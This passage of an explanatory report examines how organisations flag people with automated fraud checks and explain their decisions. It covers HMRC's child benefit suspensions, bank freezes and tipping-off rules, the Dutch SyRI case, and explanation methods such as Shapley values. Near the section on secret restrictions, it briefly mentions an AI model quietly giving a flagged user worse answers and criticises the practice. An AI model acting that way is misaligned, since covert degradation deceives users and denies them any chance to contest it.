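| EU GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to a significant, solely automated decision: which data the organisation used, and how | General information when it collects the data, and an explanation normally within a month of a request | Human intervention and a chance to respond and contest, or the safeguards in the law that authorises the decision | Does not apply if a human took a meaningful part |
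| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The same people: how the organisation reached this decision | With the decision | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest, with an answer in one month, or three if complex | Does not apply if a human took a meaningful part |
| EU Digital Services Act | Users whose content, payments or account a hosting service restricts: the facts, the rule and any use of automation | By the time the restriction takes effect | On most platforms, a free complaint for six months, then a certified dispute body; court | No notice of a flag that leads to no restriction |
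| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system: its role and the main elements of the decision | On request, probably not before December 2027, and later or never for many older systems | None in Article 86 | Excludes the detection of financial fraud |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | People who suffer an adverse outcome in a covered field: the decision, the tool's role and their rights | General notice before use, and details within 30 days of the decision | Correction of data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" | Excludes some or all fraud prevention |
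| California's privacy regulations | Consumers subject to a significant decision made without human involvement: the purpose, logic and outcome | General notice before use, and details normally within 45 days of a request | Usually an opt-out or a human appeal | Does not apply if a human was properly involved, or to government bodies and much bank data |

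## Deciding whether to act before or after telling the person

Most of the laws described so far govern what an organisation must explain, and few stop it from suspending a payment first. The organisation therefore often chooses whether to act before or after telling the person. For Joan, that choice mattered more than the wording of the letter, because she had already lost her income when she opened it.

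| Order of events | When it is defensible |
|---|---|
| Check existing records and clear the flag without contacting the person | When the check is quick and the payment or service continues in the meantime |
| Ask the person first and act later | In most cases where someone depends on a payment or service and a short delay would not cause a large loss |
| Act and tell the person at once | When waiting could cause serious harm that nobody can reverse |
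| Act and let the person find out | Almost never, unless the law forbids telling them |

### Clearing people without contacting them

In 2024 and 2025 the IRS resolved 955,000 of the returns its identity theft filters had selected, about one in eight, without sending the taxpayer a notice. These taxpayers didn't have to decipher a letter or pass an identity check. But the IRS holds a refund while it checks, so some of them may have noticed that their money was late without knowing why. A deployer that clears flags without telling people should set a time limit, perhaps a few days, and then write to anyone whose payment it is still holding.

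If staff check records without telling the person, they should use the results only to clear people. HMRC's search of payroll records can show that a claimant has a job in the UK, but finding no job proves little because the records don't cover the self-employed. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, self-employed people and people on benefits make up most of the cases, so staff still have to ask them.

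The worst option is to let people find out for themselves, as happened to the Michigan claimants who learned they were accused of fraud when the state took their wages. A deployer can also do this by accident. HMRC posted its letters when it suspended payments, but an advice group later warned that HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. A family whose payment was due sooner would have found out when the money didn't arrive. An organisation that acts first needs a faster way to tell people than the post.

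### How HMRC tested the travel data

After a parent claims child benefit for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child is 16, so it can go on for years paying someone who has moved abroad. It originally estimated its losses from such cases at £10 million to £30 million a year, out of £270 million lost to all fraud and error in child benefit.

It began discussing travel records with the Home Office in 2021. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office warned that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not include border records of people arriving.

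Some of the mistakes about cancelled trips were cruel. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes two women whose payments HMRC stopped. One did not board her plane because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. The other missed her trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

The law that allowed the Home Office and HMRC to share data required a pilot, which ran from March to December 2024. The Home Office searched for a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries after its payroll check. HMRC suspended each claimant's payments when it opened the enquiry, and ended payments to anyone who did not reply. It found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries.

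The first published result was higher. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that nearly three-quarters were ineligible and only 933 were eligible. By the time the National Audit Office published its report, the number of eligible claimants had risen to 1,411. Appeals explain much of the change. According to The Detail, claimants overturned about 14% of the findings against them. Even the 61% probably includes some eligible people who never answered.

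The pilot was also too small to reveal problems in Northern Ireland. An HMRC director estimated at a parliamentary hearing that it had included only about 140 cases there (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026).

### What went wrong in the rollout

HMRC changed the process before expanding it. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry and lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The form grew from 14 questions in the pilot to 73, including 27 about the claimant's partner, and HMRC sent out the new version without testing it.

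A third change, which HMRC did not notice, was that the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. As a result, the search could flag a parent for an absence that had ended before the child was born, and HMRC asked people to document holidays from years earlier. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that Simon Pilbrow spent five days in Vienna with his family in 2023. He flew both ways through Heathrow, so neither a ferry nor a land border explains why HMRC had no record of his return.

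After these changes, the pilot's 61% no longer described the system HMRC was using, and nobody measured precision again before the rollout began in August. HMRC also did not report its planned changes to the cross-government board that approved the wider data sharing, and the rules did not clearly require it to.

Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden". By late October it was opening more than 5,000 enquiries a week, each with an immediate suspension. In one week at the end of that month, its staff handled 3,205 calls about the scheme, up from 132 in mid-September. Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" the payroll check, but the National Audit Office traced the omission to the decision at the May workshop.

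HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October and quickly stopped opening new enquiries, apologised and gave people four more weeks to send evidence. It also trained the temporary staff to run a simpler payroll check, which led it to restore payments automatically to 5,327 families by mid-November, 22% of all those whose payments it had suspended. It could have cleared most of these 5,327 families without contacting them if it had run the check first. By the end of December, it had closed 93% of the enquiries into eligible families, leaving about 1,000 without a result. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume.

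### HMRC's reasons for suspending first

HMRC told the National Audit Office that child benefit law gives it discretion to suspend a payment when someone's eligibility is in question, and that it had done this in similar small exercises. It also thought that the high share of ineligible claimants in the pilot supported immediate suspension, and that the burden on wrongly flagged families was preferable to asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. An internal document obtained by The Detail says that suspending payments would protect public money as well as "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility".

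HMRC has the legal discretion to suspend payments first, but that doesn't show that it should. A practice that is tolerable in a small exercise, where experienced staff can correct mistakes quickly, may be harmful at 5,000 cases a week. The comparison with asking everyone is a good argument for using travel data to choose whom to ask, but HMRC could have asked the same 23,794 families without stopping their payments.

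The argument that suspending payments prompts people to reply is stronger. The IRS experiment showed that few people respond to official letters, and HMRC dropped telephone interviews from its pilot because so few claimants attended. A missing payment is much harder to ignore. However, HMRC can get the same effect by suspending payments only for people who don't answer the first letter, which avoids punishing those who would have replied within a week.

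### Why the results kept changing

Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the latest figures in a letter to the Treasury Committee in September. By 27 July HMRC had found about 14,400 of the suspended families eligible and 9,300 ineligible. The letter also shows how much the result depended on when someone asked:

| Date | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible | Cases still open |
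|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% | 20,800 |
| End of December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% | 100 |

HMRC closed eligible families' cases first because these families telephoned, sent documents or had payroll records that cleared them. It closed most of the cases against ineligible families in January and February. Anyone who judged the scheme at Christmas by its closed cases would have thought that more than nine in ten flags were wrong.

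HMRC also miscounted how many families it had confirmed as eligible. At the January hearing, Marks told MPs that it had confirmed 71% by the end of December. HMRC's revised figure for that date is 54%, or 12,800 families.

The final 39% is still inexact. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that about 5,600 people had not responded to letters or calls and that HMRC therefore deemed them to have left the country. Many of the 9,300 ineligible claimants probably never replied, and some may never have left.

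HMRC thinks the rollout found fewer ineligible claimants than the pilot because HMRC had started accepting confirmation by telephone. Marks called this a "very high-trust model", in which HMRC restored payments after a phone call or any other contact. But the lower standard of proof can't explain the 5,327 families cleared through payroll records. Of the remaining families, 49% were ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. The telephone rule and the five-year search may each explain some of that gap.

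In Northern Ireland, HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants and found 744 of them eligible, so only 10% of the flags were right. An official who relied on the pilot's average would have thought a flag there was six times as likely to be right as it actually was.

### The restart in March 2026

HMRC now asks claimants for evidence before it suspends a payment, and gives them one month to reply. If they miss the deadline, it suspends the payment and allows another month before it makes a final decision. It checks payroll records at the start, excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flight records. It no longer asks for letters from doctors or schools, and claimants can send their evidence online.

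The second rollout began with only 50 new enquiries a week. A separate team checked how staff had handled every case, and staff called and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the new forms. HMRC should have run a second pilot like this before August 2025.

Advice groups told HMRC they were still concerned that a month is tight when letters arrive late and that the deadlines in its new letters were unclear. One suggested asking people whether they had made the journey in the records. That question would have settled the case of the woman in intensive care much faster than a request for bank statements.

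By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed cases, the person was ineligible. Marks treats this as evidence that the scheme still works. The result is encouraging, but HMRC had closed only 16% of the cases, and the first rollout showed how unrepresentative early results can be. The ineligible share could rise as HMRC reaches decisions about people who have not replied.

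HMRC also expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast for the whole scheme. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to search a longer period of travel records. It promises to exclude absences that ended before the claim began and not to investigate anyone twice for the same absence. It should measure precision again before expanding, because the current search's error rates can't be assumed to apply to the longer one.

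### What a month's notice would have cost

This rough estimate uses published figures but does not come from HMRC or the National Audit Office. Suppose HMRC had written to every family in the first rollout and kept paying them for one more month. About 9,000 of the families were ineligible. At £27.05 a week, the 2026–27 rate for one child, each would have received another £117, or about £1.1 million in total. HMRC estimates its gross savings from these cases at £60 million, so the extra month would have cost less than 2% of the savings. About 14,000 eligible families would have received £1.6 million on time instead of late.

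That is about £75 for each eligible family protected. The same calculation works for any regular payment:

cost per eligible family = payment during the notice period × p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the system's precision. If 61% of the flags had been right, as in the pilot, the cost would have been £183. If it had been 95%, the cost would have been more than £2,200, and a shorter notice period or a telephone call might have been a better use of public money. At £75, and probably at £183, a month's notice seems well worth the cost, because the alternative is to leave a family without income while it collects documents to prove that it lives at home.

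The estimate leaves out several things. Many families have more than one child, which raises both the cost and the amount that eligible families keep. Some eligible families would have missed the deadline and lost their payments anyway. HMRC would have paid for a second letter to people who did not reply, but would have had fewer calls to answer and fewer payments to restore. It might also have recovered some of the £1.1 million, although collecting a debt from someone abroad is difficult. The estimate also excludes distress, missed rent and the effect on public trust.

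The largest uncertainty is whether advance notice would help ineligible people keep their benefit permanently. HMRC's £60 million is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than four years of payments for one child, so it evidently includes much more than the first few months of payments. If another 170 ineligible families had used the extra month to prepare a convincing lie, the cost of giving notice would have doubled. But HMRC asks for evidence in either case, and someone willing to forge a bank statement can do so just as well after a suspension. The risk probably depends more on the standard of proof than on whether notice comes before or after the suspension.

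### When acting first is right

Asking first works for child benefit because HMRC pays it in small, regular amounts and can stop at any time. But if the IRS sends a $3,000 tax refund to a thief, it may never get the money back, so it has good reason to hold a suspicious refund before writing to the taxpayer. That risk does not justify holding the refund for months when a letter gets lost.

Acting first can be reasonable even when most flags are wrong. Suppose a bank's software flags transfers of £10,000 to new recipients, and 5% of the flags are right. If the bank let all these payments through and could not recover them, its customers would lose an average of £500 per flag. Holding each payment for an hour while the customer answers a text message would be a minor inconvenience for most people. Freezing the customer's whole account for a week could cost an innocent person more than £500,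 and would prevent few further losses.

The same reasoning applies to messages likely to cause immediate harm. If someone posts a link that steals passwords, a platform that waits a day for the sender's explanation may leave thousands of people exposed. It should hide the post at once and then ask the sender about it. If the sender turns out to be a security researcher warning others about the link, the platform can restore the post within hours. It has much less reason to close the sender's account before hearing from them, because hiding the post has already removed the danger.

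A deployer that acts first should take the smallest step that prevents the harm, tell the person the same day and have someone review the case quickly. It should also set an end date, after which the measure lapses unless a staff member renews it and records why. Without an end date, delays in opening mail can prolong a temporary measure.

Interim protection can be partial. A bank that must freeze an account can still let the customer withdraw enough for food and rent. A benefits agency that doubts one child's eligibility can keep paying for the others. If a claimant replies on the last day of the notice period, the agency should keep paying until someone has read her evidence, since the agency is responsible for any delay after that.

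Continued payments carry a risk for claimants, because HMRC may recover any overpayment if it decides they were ineligible. A family that honestly misunderstood the residency rules could owe another £117 for each month the check lasted. The agency should warn claimants about this at the start and let them pause the payments. Joan, who knows she never moved, could then safely keep receiving hers.

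## Deciding what may be kept from the person

An organisation that tells someone about a flag may still withhold part of what it knows, usually because the law forbids disclosure, an explanation would help wrongdoers, or the method is a trade secret. Each reason can justify withholding some details, but organisations often use them to withhold everything.

### Suspicion reports in the United States

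US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, this duty starts at $5,000. The duty covers money the bank suspects is illegal and unusual transactions for which it can find no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report. It may not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it, because a suspect might destroy evidence or threaten whoever filed the report.

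The same rule exempts "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents" from this secrecy. But banks often refuse to explain a frozen or closed account because they think any explanation would imply that they had filed a report, according to *Fraud in Focus*, Sanchez-Adams's (2025) testimony to Congress for the National Consumer Law Center. Sanchez-Adams asked regulators to clarify what banks may tell customers.

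FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (September 2026), issued with four banking regulators, confirms that a bank may tell a customer it has restricted or closed her account over suspected fraud. The bank may also discuss the dates, amounts and parties involved, and ask what a payment was for. All of this is allowed even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists. Asking is often in the bank's interest too, because the customer may have a reasonable explanation the bank lacked, such as a contract showing that she just sold a car. But the statement creates no new duty, so a bank may still say nothing.

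### Tipping off in the United Kingdom

In the UK, staff of banks and other regulated businesses can go to prison for up to two years for "tipping off". Under section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, they commit this offence if they reveal a money laundering report or investigation and doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Staff therefore have to judge the likely harm themselves. The US ban applies even when disclosure would be harmless.

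A recent case gives bank staff reason to be cautious. Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA “tipping off” offence* describes the conviction of William Osmond, a solicitor who told a client that the Serious Fraud Office was asking about a London property purchase and discussed with him how to answer. The court held that prosecutors need not prove any damage to the investigation, and the law firm notes that they need not prove intent either. Bank staff will probably tell customers too little, since they risk prosecution for saying too much and face no penalty for withholding more than they need to.

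A UK bank that suspects a payment involves criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against a money laundering charge before making the payment. The agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) reports more than 57,000 such requests in 2023/24. Its older guidance, *SARs Regime Good Practice* (2018), says the agency has seven working days to answer. If it refuses, the bank must hold the payment for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend this. The agency aims to refuse only when it expects investigators to seek a court order over the money, so most innocent customers should wait no longer than the seven working days.

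Even so, a possibility that is "more than fanciful" is enough suspicion to start the wait. The 2018 guidance also gives banks no advice on what to tell a customer who asks where her money is, which is the conversation staff need the most help with.

### The UK's new rules on closing accounts

Until recently a UK bank could close an account with two months' notice and no explanation. For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require 90 days' notice, instructions for complaining, and reasons detailed and specific enough for the customer to understand why the account is being closed. The old rules still apply to older accounts. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) estimates that the changes will cost providers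 £76.1 million over ten years.

The new rules help customers least when a bank suspects a crime. A bank need not send any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, including fraud. An earlier draft required reasonable belief, but HM Treasury lowered the standard after firms objected that it was too hard to meet. A flag from a system with 5% precision should not by itself amount to reasonable grounds, though the regulations set no minimum.

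The exception is also broader than it needs to be, because it removes the notice and the reasons together. A bank may have good grounds for closing a criminal's account today instead of in 90 days, but those grounds don't justify withholding a letter today with the closure date, any facts the bank can safely disclose, and the ombudsman's address.

### How often banks freeze the wrong account

No published figure shows what share of frozen accounts belong to innocent people, but consumer advocates have evidence that the number is large. Sanchez-Adams cites a 2022 order requiring Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people. The bank had wrongly frozen or closed accounts between 2011 and 2016, relying largely on an automated fraud detection system. She also reports that complaints to the CFPB about closed accounts have more than doubled since 2017, although people can complain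 about a justified closure too.

Her most striking figure, that 90–95% of the people banks report are probably innocent, is her weakest. It comes from a study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, in which a sample of large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. The institute based its conclusion on law enforcement giving feedback on a median of 4% of the reports. But police may ignore a report because they are busy, or use it without telling the bank. The banks' own reviews are more informative, because they led to reports on only 4% of the alerts. That does not prove that the people flagged in the other 96% were innocent, but it is a strong reason not to freeze an account on an alert alone.

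### When an explanation helps a cheat

The second ground for secrecy, usually called the gaming argument, is that people who know how a system works will change whatever it measures without changing their conduct. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and colleagues modelled this in *Strategic Classification* (2016) as a game in which a person alters her recorded features if the benefit exceeds the cost. For fraud detection, a simple version is that gaming pays when

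B × (q − q′) > c

where B is what the cheat stands to gain, q is the chance that the system stops her now, q′ is the chance after she changes her behaviour, and c is the cost of the change. Suppose a bank stops 90% of fraudulent transfers of £10,000 or more but only 10% of smaller ones. A thief who learns this can send two payments of £5,000 and expect to keep about £8,000 more, for a minute's extra work. That threshold is worth protecting.

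The record in Joan's case is different because, if she really had moved abroad, she would already know that she had not flown home, and she could not go back and take the flight. The record is in fact misleading, and she needs to know about it to correct it. In general, cheats learn little from seeing records of their own past, and innocent people need to see those records in case they are wrong.

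The distinction is not perfect, because disclosing a fact also reveals what the system checks. A claimant who learns that her agency checks flights could leave by ferry next time, or book a return flight and not board it. A gang that submits 50 applications with small variations could compare the replies and work out the rules. A deployer can reduce both risks by relying on evidence that is hard to fake, such as an employer's payroll records, and by checking some cases at random.

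Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a system in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. They ask how closely the measured factor tracks what the deployer cares about, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it would produce a wrong decision. For example, a borrower who pays off her debts to improve her score has not cheated anyone. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), worry more about the harms of gaming, because deployers respond with countermeasures that can make decisions less fair or less efficient. Both articles give good reason to examine each item separately, as this table does for a benefits agency or a bank.

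| Item | What a cheat could do with it | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded facts about the person | Very little, as the events are over | Disclose |
| Where the record came from | Avoid that source next time | Disclose, because she may need it to find the error |
| The exact threshold | Stay just below it | Withhold |
| The detection rules and their weights | Change whatever is cheapest to change | Withhold, but describe the main factors |
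| The name of an informant | Threaten or punish them | Withhold, but disclose the allegation if this is safe |

There is little evidence that notices have helped offenders. People do exploit published thresholds. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and enough people split their deposits to stay below the limit that Congress made this a crime. Osmond's case shows that a warning can help someone prepare answers, but that warning revealed an investigation, and a letter about a missing flight need not reveal one. American lenders have given reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s and still rely on scores. This is only mildly reassuring, because an unpaid debt is harder to hide than a new telephone number.

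### The Dutch system and the list that people could not see

The Dutch government used the gaming argument to defend SyRI, a system that combined records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials used it in particular neighbourhoods, many of them poor. If the software marked someone as a risk, it produced a report that an agency could investigate. The law did not require anyone to tell that person. People could ask whether they were in the register of reports, but few would think to do so because they had never heard of it.

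Civil society groups sued, and the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the system was too opaque for anyone to check and that the law lacked safeguards to make up for this. It also found that a risk report significantly affected a person even though it was not a decision. The court did not require the state to publish every indicator, and it left room for a secret model under proper independent control.

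The concern that disclosure helps people game a system does not justify hiding an outdated record from the person it describes. The Dutch tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud in a list known as FSV, which held about 270,000 people by the time the authority switched it off in 2020. Some of them could not get a payment plan for their tax debts because of an entry they did not know existed. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million after finding that the list had no legal basis, contained incorrect and outdated information, kept entries for too long and was poorly secured. Secrecy made the errors harder to catch, because the people best able to notice them could not see their entries.

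A British bank customer can be in a similar position. The consumer group Which? points out that a Cifas marker does not appear on a credit report. A customer whom several banks have turned away could therefore check her credit file and find nothing wrong.

### Trade secrets

A company that spent years building a fraud model has a fair claim to stop competitors from copying it. Competitors would need the model's weights, code or training data to do that, and a flagged person seldom needs any of these. An explanation such as "You changed your telephone number on 2 May" states a fact about the customer and gives competitors nothing useful. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's highest court rejected trade secrets as a ground for blanket secrecy.

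Sometimes a person can't test a result without the formula. Houston's school district could dismiss teachers over ratings from a company's secret software. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the ratings. The judge said the company could keep its secrets, but the proper remedy would be to stop the district from using the secret ratings for decisions of this kind. This rightly puts the burden on the district, which chose the software. A deployer can avoid the problem by buying a system only if the contract lets it disclose the facts behind each flag and lets an independent reviewer inspect the rest.

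### How to withhold part of the story

Staff should start with the full explanation and remove only what would cause harm. If a neighbour reported Joan for moving to Spain, the agency can leave out the neighbour's name and still ask her whether she has moved. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied a similar principle to terrorism suspects under control orders. It held that they must be told enough about the allegations to give their lawyers effective instructions, and benefit claimants should be told at least as much.

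The letter should also disclose that something is missing, so that the person knows to ask someone else to look at it. Banks have a difficulty here, because "we are legally unable to tell you more" could itself reveal a suspicion report. They can solve it by putting the same general sentence in every letter about a restricted account, whether or not a report exists. A US bank might write:

"We have paused your account because of a $6,200 deposit on 6 May from a company that has not paid you before. Please tell us what it was for and send any invoice. We do not share every detail of our security checks with customers."

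This gives an honest customer something to answer. But a bank should be careful about where it sends the letter, because a criminal may control the customer's phone. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepts this as a possible reason for not contacting someone about a block, in *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*. The bank should first try another channel, such as a branch or a verified address.

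Whoever withholds an item should record what it is, what harm disclosure would cause and who approved the decision. The harm should be described specifically enough to review, such as "would reveal the daily limit at which we stop transfers" rather than "could assist fraud". The record should also include an end date, perhaps 90 days away, when staff either disclose the item or write down why disclosing it would still be harmful. A bank can set an end date for anything it withholds by choice, but not for what the law requires it to keep secret.

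Finally, someone outside the organisation should be able to read the whole file. The Financial Conduct Authority's *DISP 3.5 Resolution of complaints by the Ombudsman* lets the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service accept evidence in confidence and give the other side only an "edited version, summary or description". In the Service's decision *DRN-5498542*, a First Direct customer complained that the bank had closed his accounts without explanation, so he could not address its concerns. The ombudsman read the bank's confidential evidence, found no improper reason for the closure and rejected the complaint without telling him what the concerns were.

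That review gave him real protection against bias or an invented excuse, but less against an honest mistake, because the ombudsman had the bank's evidence but not the answer he might have given to it. An inspector in this position should first decide whether the organisation could safely have disclosed more. If it could not, she can still ask the person neutral questions, such as "Who paid you in September, and what for?", and compare the answers with the file.

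### Whether a restriction can itself be secret

Some deployers hide the restriction as well as the reason. A platform might let a trader keep posting but show her posts to almost nobody. The best argument for this is that a spammer who sees a ban can open a new account within minutes, whereas one who does not notice the limit wastes time on the old account. The Digital Services Act accounts for this by exempting deceptive, high-volume commercial content from its duty to give reasons.

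The same tactic is much harder to justify when it is used on an individual. The trader may conclude that nobody wants her products and cut her prices. She will not appeal, so the platform will not learn that it was wrong. Suppose it secretly limits 1,000 accounts and 95% of the flags are right. The other 50 accounts belong to honest people, but if none of them complains, the platform's staff may think the system makes no mistakes.

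Hiding a restriction from someone for a few days can be justified if telling her would probably allow serious, irreversible harm, such as the theft of other customers' savings. The deployer should have measured the system's precision, and someone outside the team that runs it should approve each case. Unless the law forbids it, the deployer should tell the person afterwards what it restricted and when, so that she can claim for her losses. Hiding a restriction indefinitely from someone who may be innocent is not justifiable, and this also applies to an AI assistant that quietly gives a flagged user worse answers.

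## Choosing reasons the person can check

After deciding what to withhold, a deployer has to choose which of the remaining facts to give as reasons. A model may use hundreds of facts, and a letter has room for only a few. Software can rank the facts, but the ranking depends on choices the recipient never sees, and two defensible methods can put different facts at the top.

### Ranking the factors in a scorecard

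A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender uses four factors and requires 190 points. Ana Costa, an invented applicant, scores 175, so the lender refuses her.

| Factor | Best possible | Average applicant | Costa | Lost against best | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 100 | 85 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| Card balances | 80 | 53 | 45 | 35 | 8 |
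| Length of residence | 60 | 24 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Income | 60 | 43 | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 300 | 205 | 175 | 125 | 30 |

Length of residence is her main problem when her score is compared with the best possible one. It drops to third when her score is compared with the average applicant's, and her payment record becomes the main problem.

If a lender compares applicants with the best possible score, a factor on which hardly anyone does well will appear in almost every notice. The average applicant also loses the most points on length of residence (36), and still passes. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, say that comparing applicants with maximum or near-maximum values is common practice, but consider a value such as the median more reasonable. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant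 with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

The choice matters most when a record is wrong. Suppose Costa's file contains a missed payment that belongs to someone else. Without it, she would get all 100 points for her payment record, her total would be 205, and the lender would accept her. But if the lender used the best possible score and gave only two reasons, the notice would list her length of residence and card balances, so she would not learn about the missed payment.

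### Shapley values for complex models

Scorecard points simply add up. In most machine learning models, the effect of one fact depends on the others. Suppose Joan's agency compares her with a reference claimant who flew home and recently confirmed her address, and whose file is otherwise identical. The model gives these scores:

| | Address confirmed recently | Address confirmed long ago |
|---|---|---|
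| Return flight on record | 20 | 30 |
| No return flight on record | 40 | 74 (Joan) |

Joan's score is 54 points higher than the reference claimant's. The missing flight adds 20 points if the address is up to date, but 44 if it is not. A Shapley value, named after a 1953 method for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players, is the average of a fact's effects over every order in which the facts could be added:

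missing flight = (20 + 44) ÷ 2 = 32

old address = (10 + 34) ÷ 2 = 22

The two values add up to 54, so they account for the whole difference. The number of scores needed doubles with each additional fact, from 4 for two facts to 64 for six and more than a million for twenty. Popular tools such as SHAP therefore use shortcuts or approximations.

The result also depends on the baseline, the person or group used for comparison. If the agency compared Joan with claimants who also had no return flight on record, the missing flight would account for none of the difference and the old address would account for all 34 points. Her letter would be about her address, so she would have no reason to look for her ferry receipt.

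Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found in simulated credit data that the main reason for a refusal can depend on the comparison group, even when the model and the applicant's record stay the same. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. Her delinquency contributed most to her score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but her credit use contributed most when she was compared with passing applicants who had delinquency histories more like hers and used 27% of their credit on average. The Shapley method doesn't determine which comparison is right, so a deployer should choose its comparison group in advance, record why, and test how often another reasonable group would change the main reason.

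A Shapley value explains the score, but the score may be a poor guide to the truth. The missing flight could add 32 points to Joan's score even if such gaps reveal almost nothing about where people near a ferry port live. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore measure a fact's contribution to the score separately from the information it adds about default. They also treat card balance, credit limit and the share of the limit in use as one group, and warn that a high value for the group does not show which of the three to name in a notice. An applicant can check "a balance of $4,100 on a limit of $5,000" against her last statement, but "revolving credit" gives her little to check.

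### Counterfactuals and their hidden assumptions

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the person's record that would reverse the result. Software searches for that change, so nobody has to divide up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend giving several such explanations in many situations, because there is usually more than one way to reach a different result. Costa needed 15 more points, so the lender could truthfully tell her that she would have passed with either lower card balances or a clean payment record.

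Barocas and colleagues found four assumptions behind the belief that counterfactuals and principal reasons are useful:

- A change in a recorded fact corresponds to something the person can do. But a borrower who changes jobs to raise her income also resets her length of employment, and may be refused again.
- A lender can compare unlike facts using only its own data. Finding the "smallest" change requires an exchange rate between, say, income and years in a job. If one lender's data equate a year with $5,000 and another's with $10,000, they may give the same person different reasons.
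- The facts matter only to this decision. Advice to stay in a job could cost someone better health insurance elsewhere.
- The model is stable, responds to each fact in one direction, and gives a yes or no. In practice lenders retrain their models, a model may prefer four years in a job to five, and the suggested change may only get the borrower a loan at a high interest rate.

Some of these problems matter mainly to people who plan to apply again. But someone contesting a decision also needs to know whether a factor counted for or against them, and the deployer can still choose which true explanation to give them. A search for easy changes might cite their card balances when the decision depended mostly on something they could not change. Barocas and colleagues warn that this could conceal discrimination, which the duty to give reasons was meant to expose.

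### Why an absurd explanation does not prove the decision wrong

An explanation can make a decision look ridiculous. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found that it refused someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 marks more should not turn a bad risk into a good one. The applicant seems to have an excellent complaint, but their argument shows why it is weaker than it looks:

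1. The complaint depends on an intuition as well as the explanation. Here the intuition is that nearly identical applicants should get the same answer. Such intuitions can fail, since a lender may rightly accept someone aged 18 and refuse someone aged 17.
2. If the intuition is correct, the model has decided at least one of the two cases wrongly.
3. Nothing shows which one. Perhaps the lender should have refused both.
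4. The explanation therefore proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near this applicant's case. Most models do, so this is not enough to reverse the decision.

They reach similar conclusions about two other common methods. LIME slightly alters a case many times and fits a simple model to the results, to show whether each fact raises or lowers the score. For the same applicant, LIME's output indicated that asking for a larger loan improved the score. This suggests that the model's estimates for some similar applicants are wrong, but perhaps by too little to change any decision. Anchors finds a rule that almost guarantees the model's result, such as refusing people who have a certain type of bank account and want a loan for more than 31 months. A loan officer may be sure that good savings should outweigh those facts. If so, the model is wrong about some people who meet both conditions,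 but not necessarily about this applicant.

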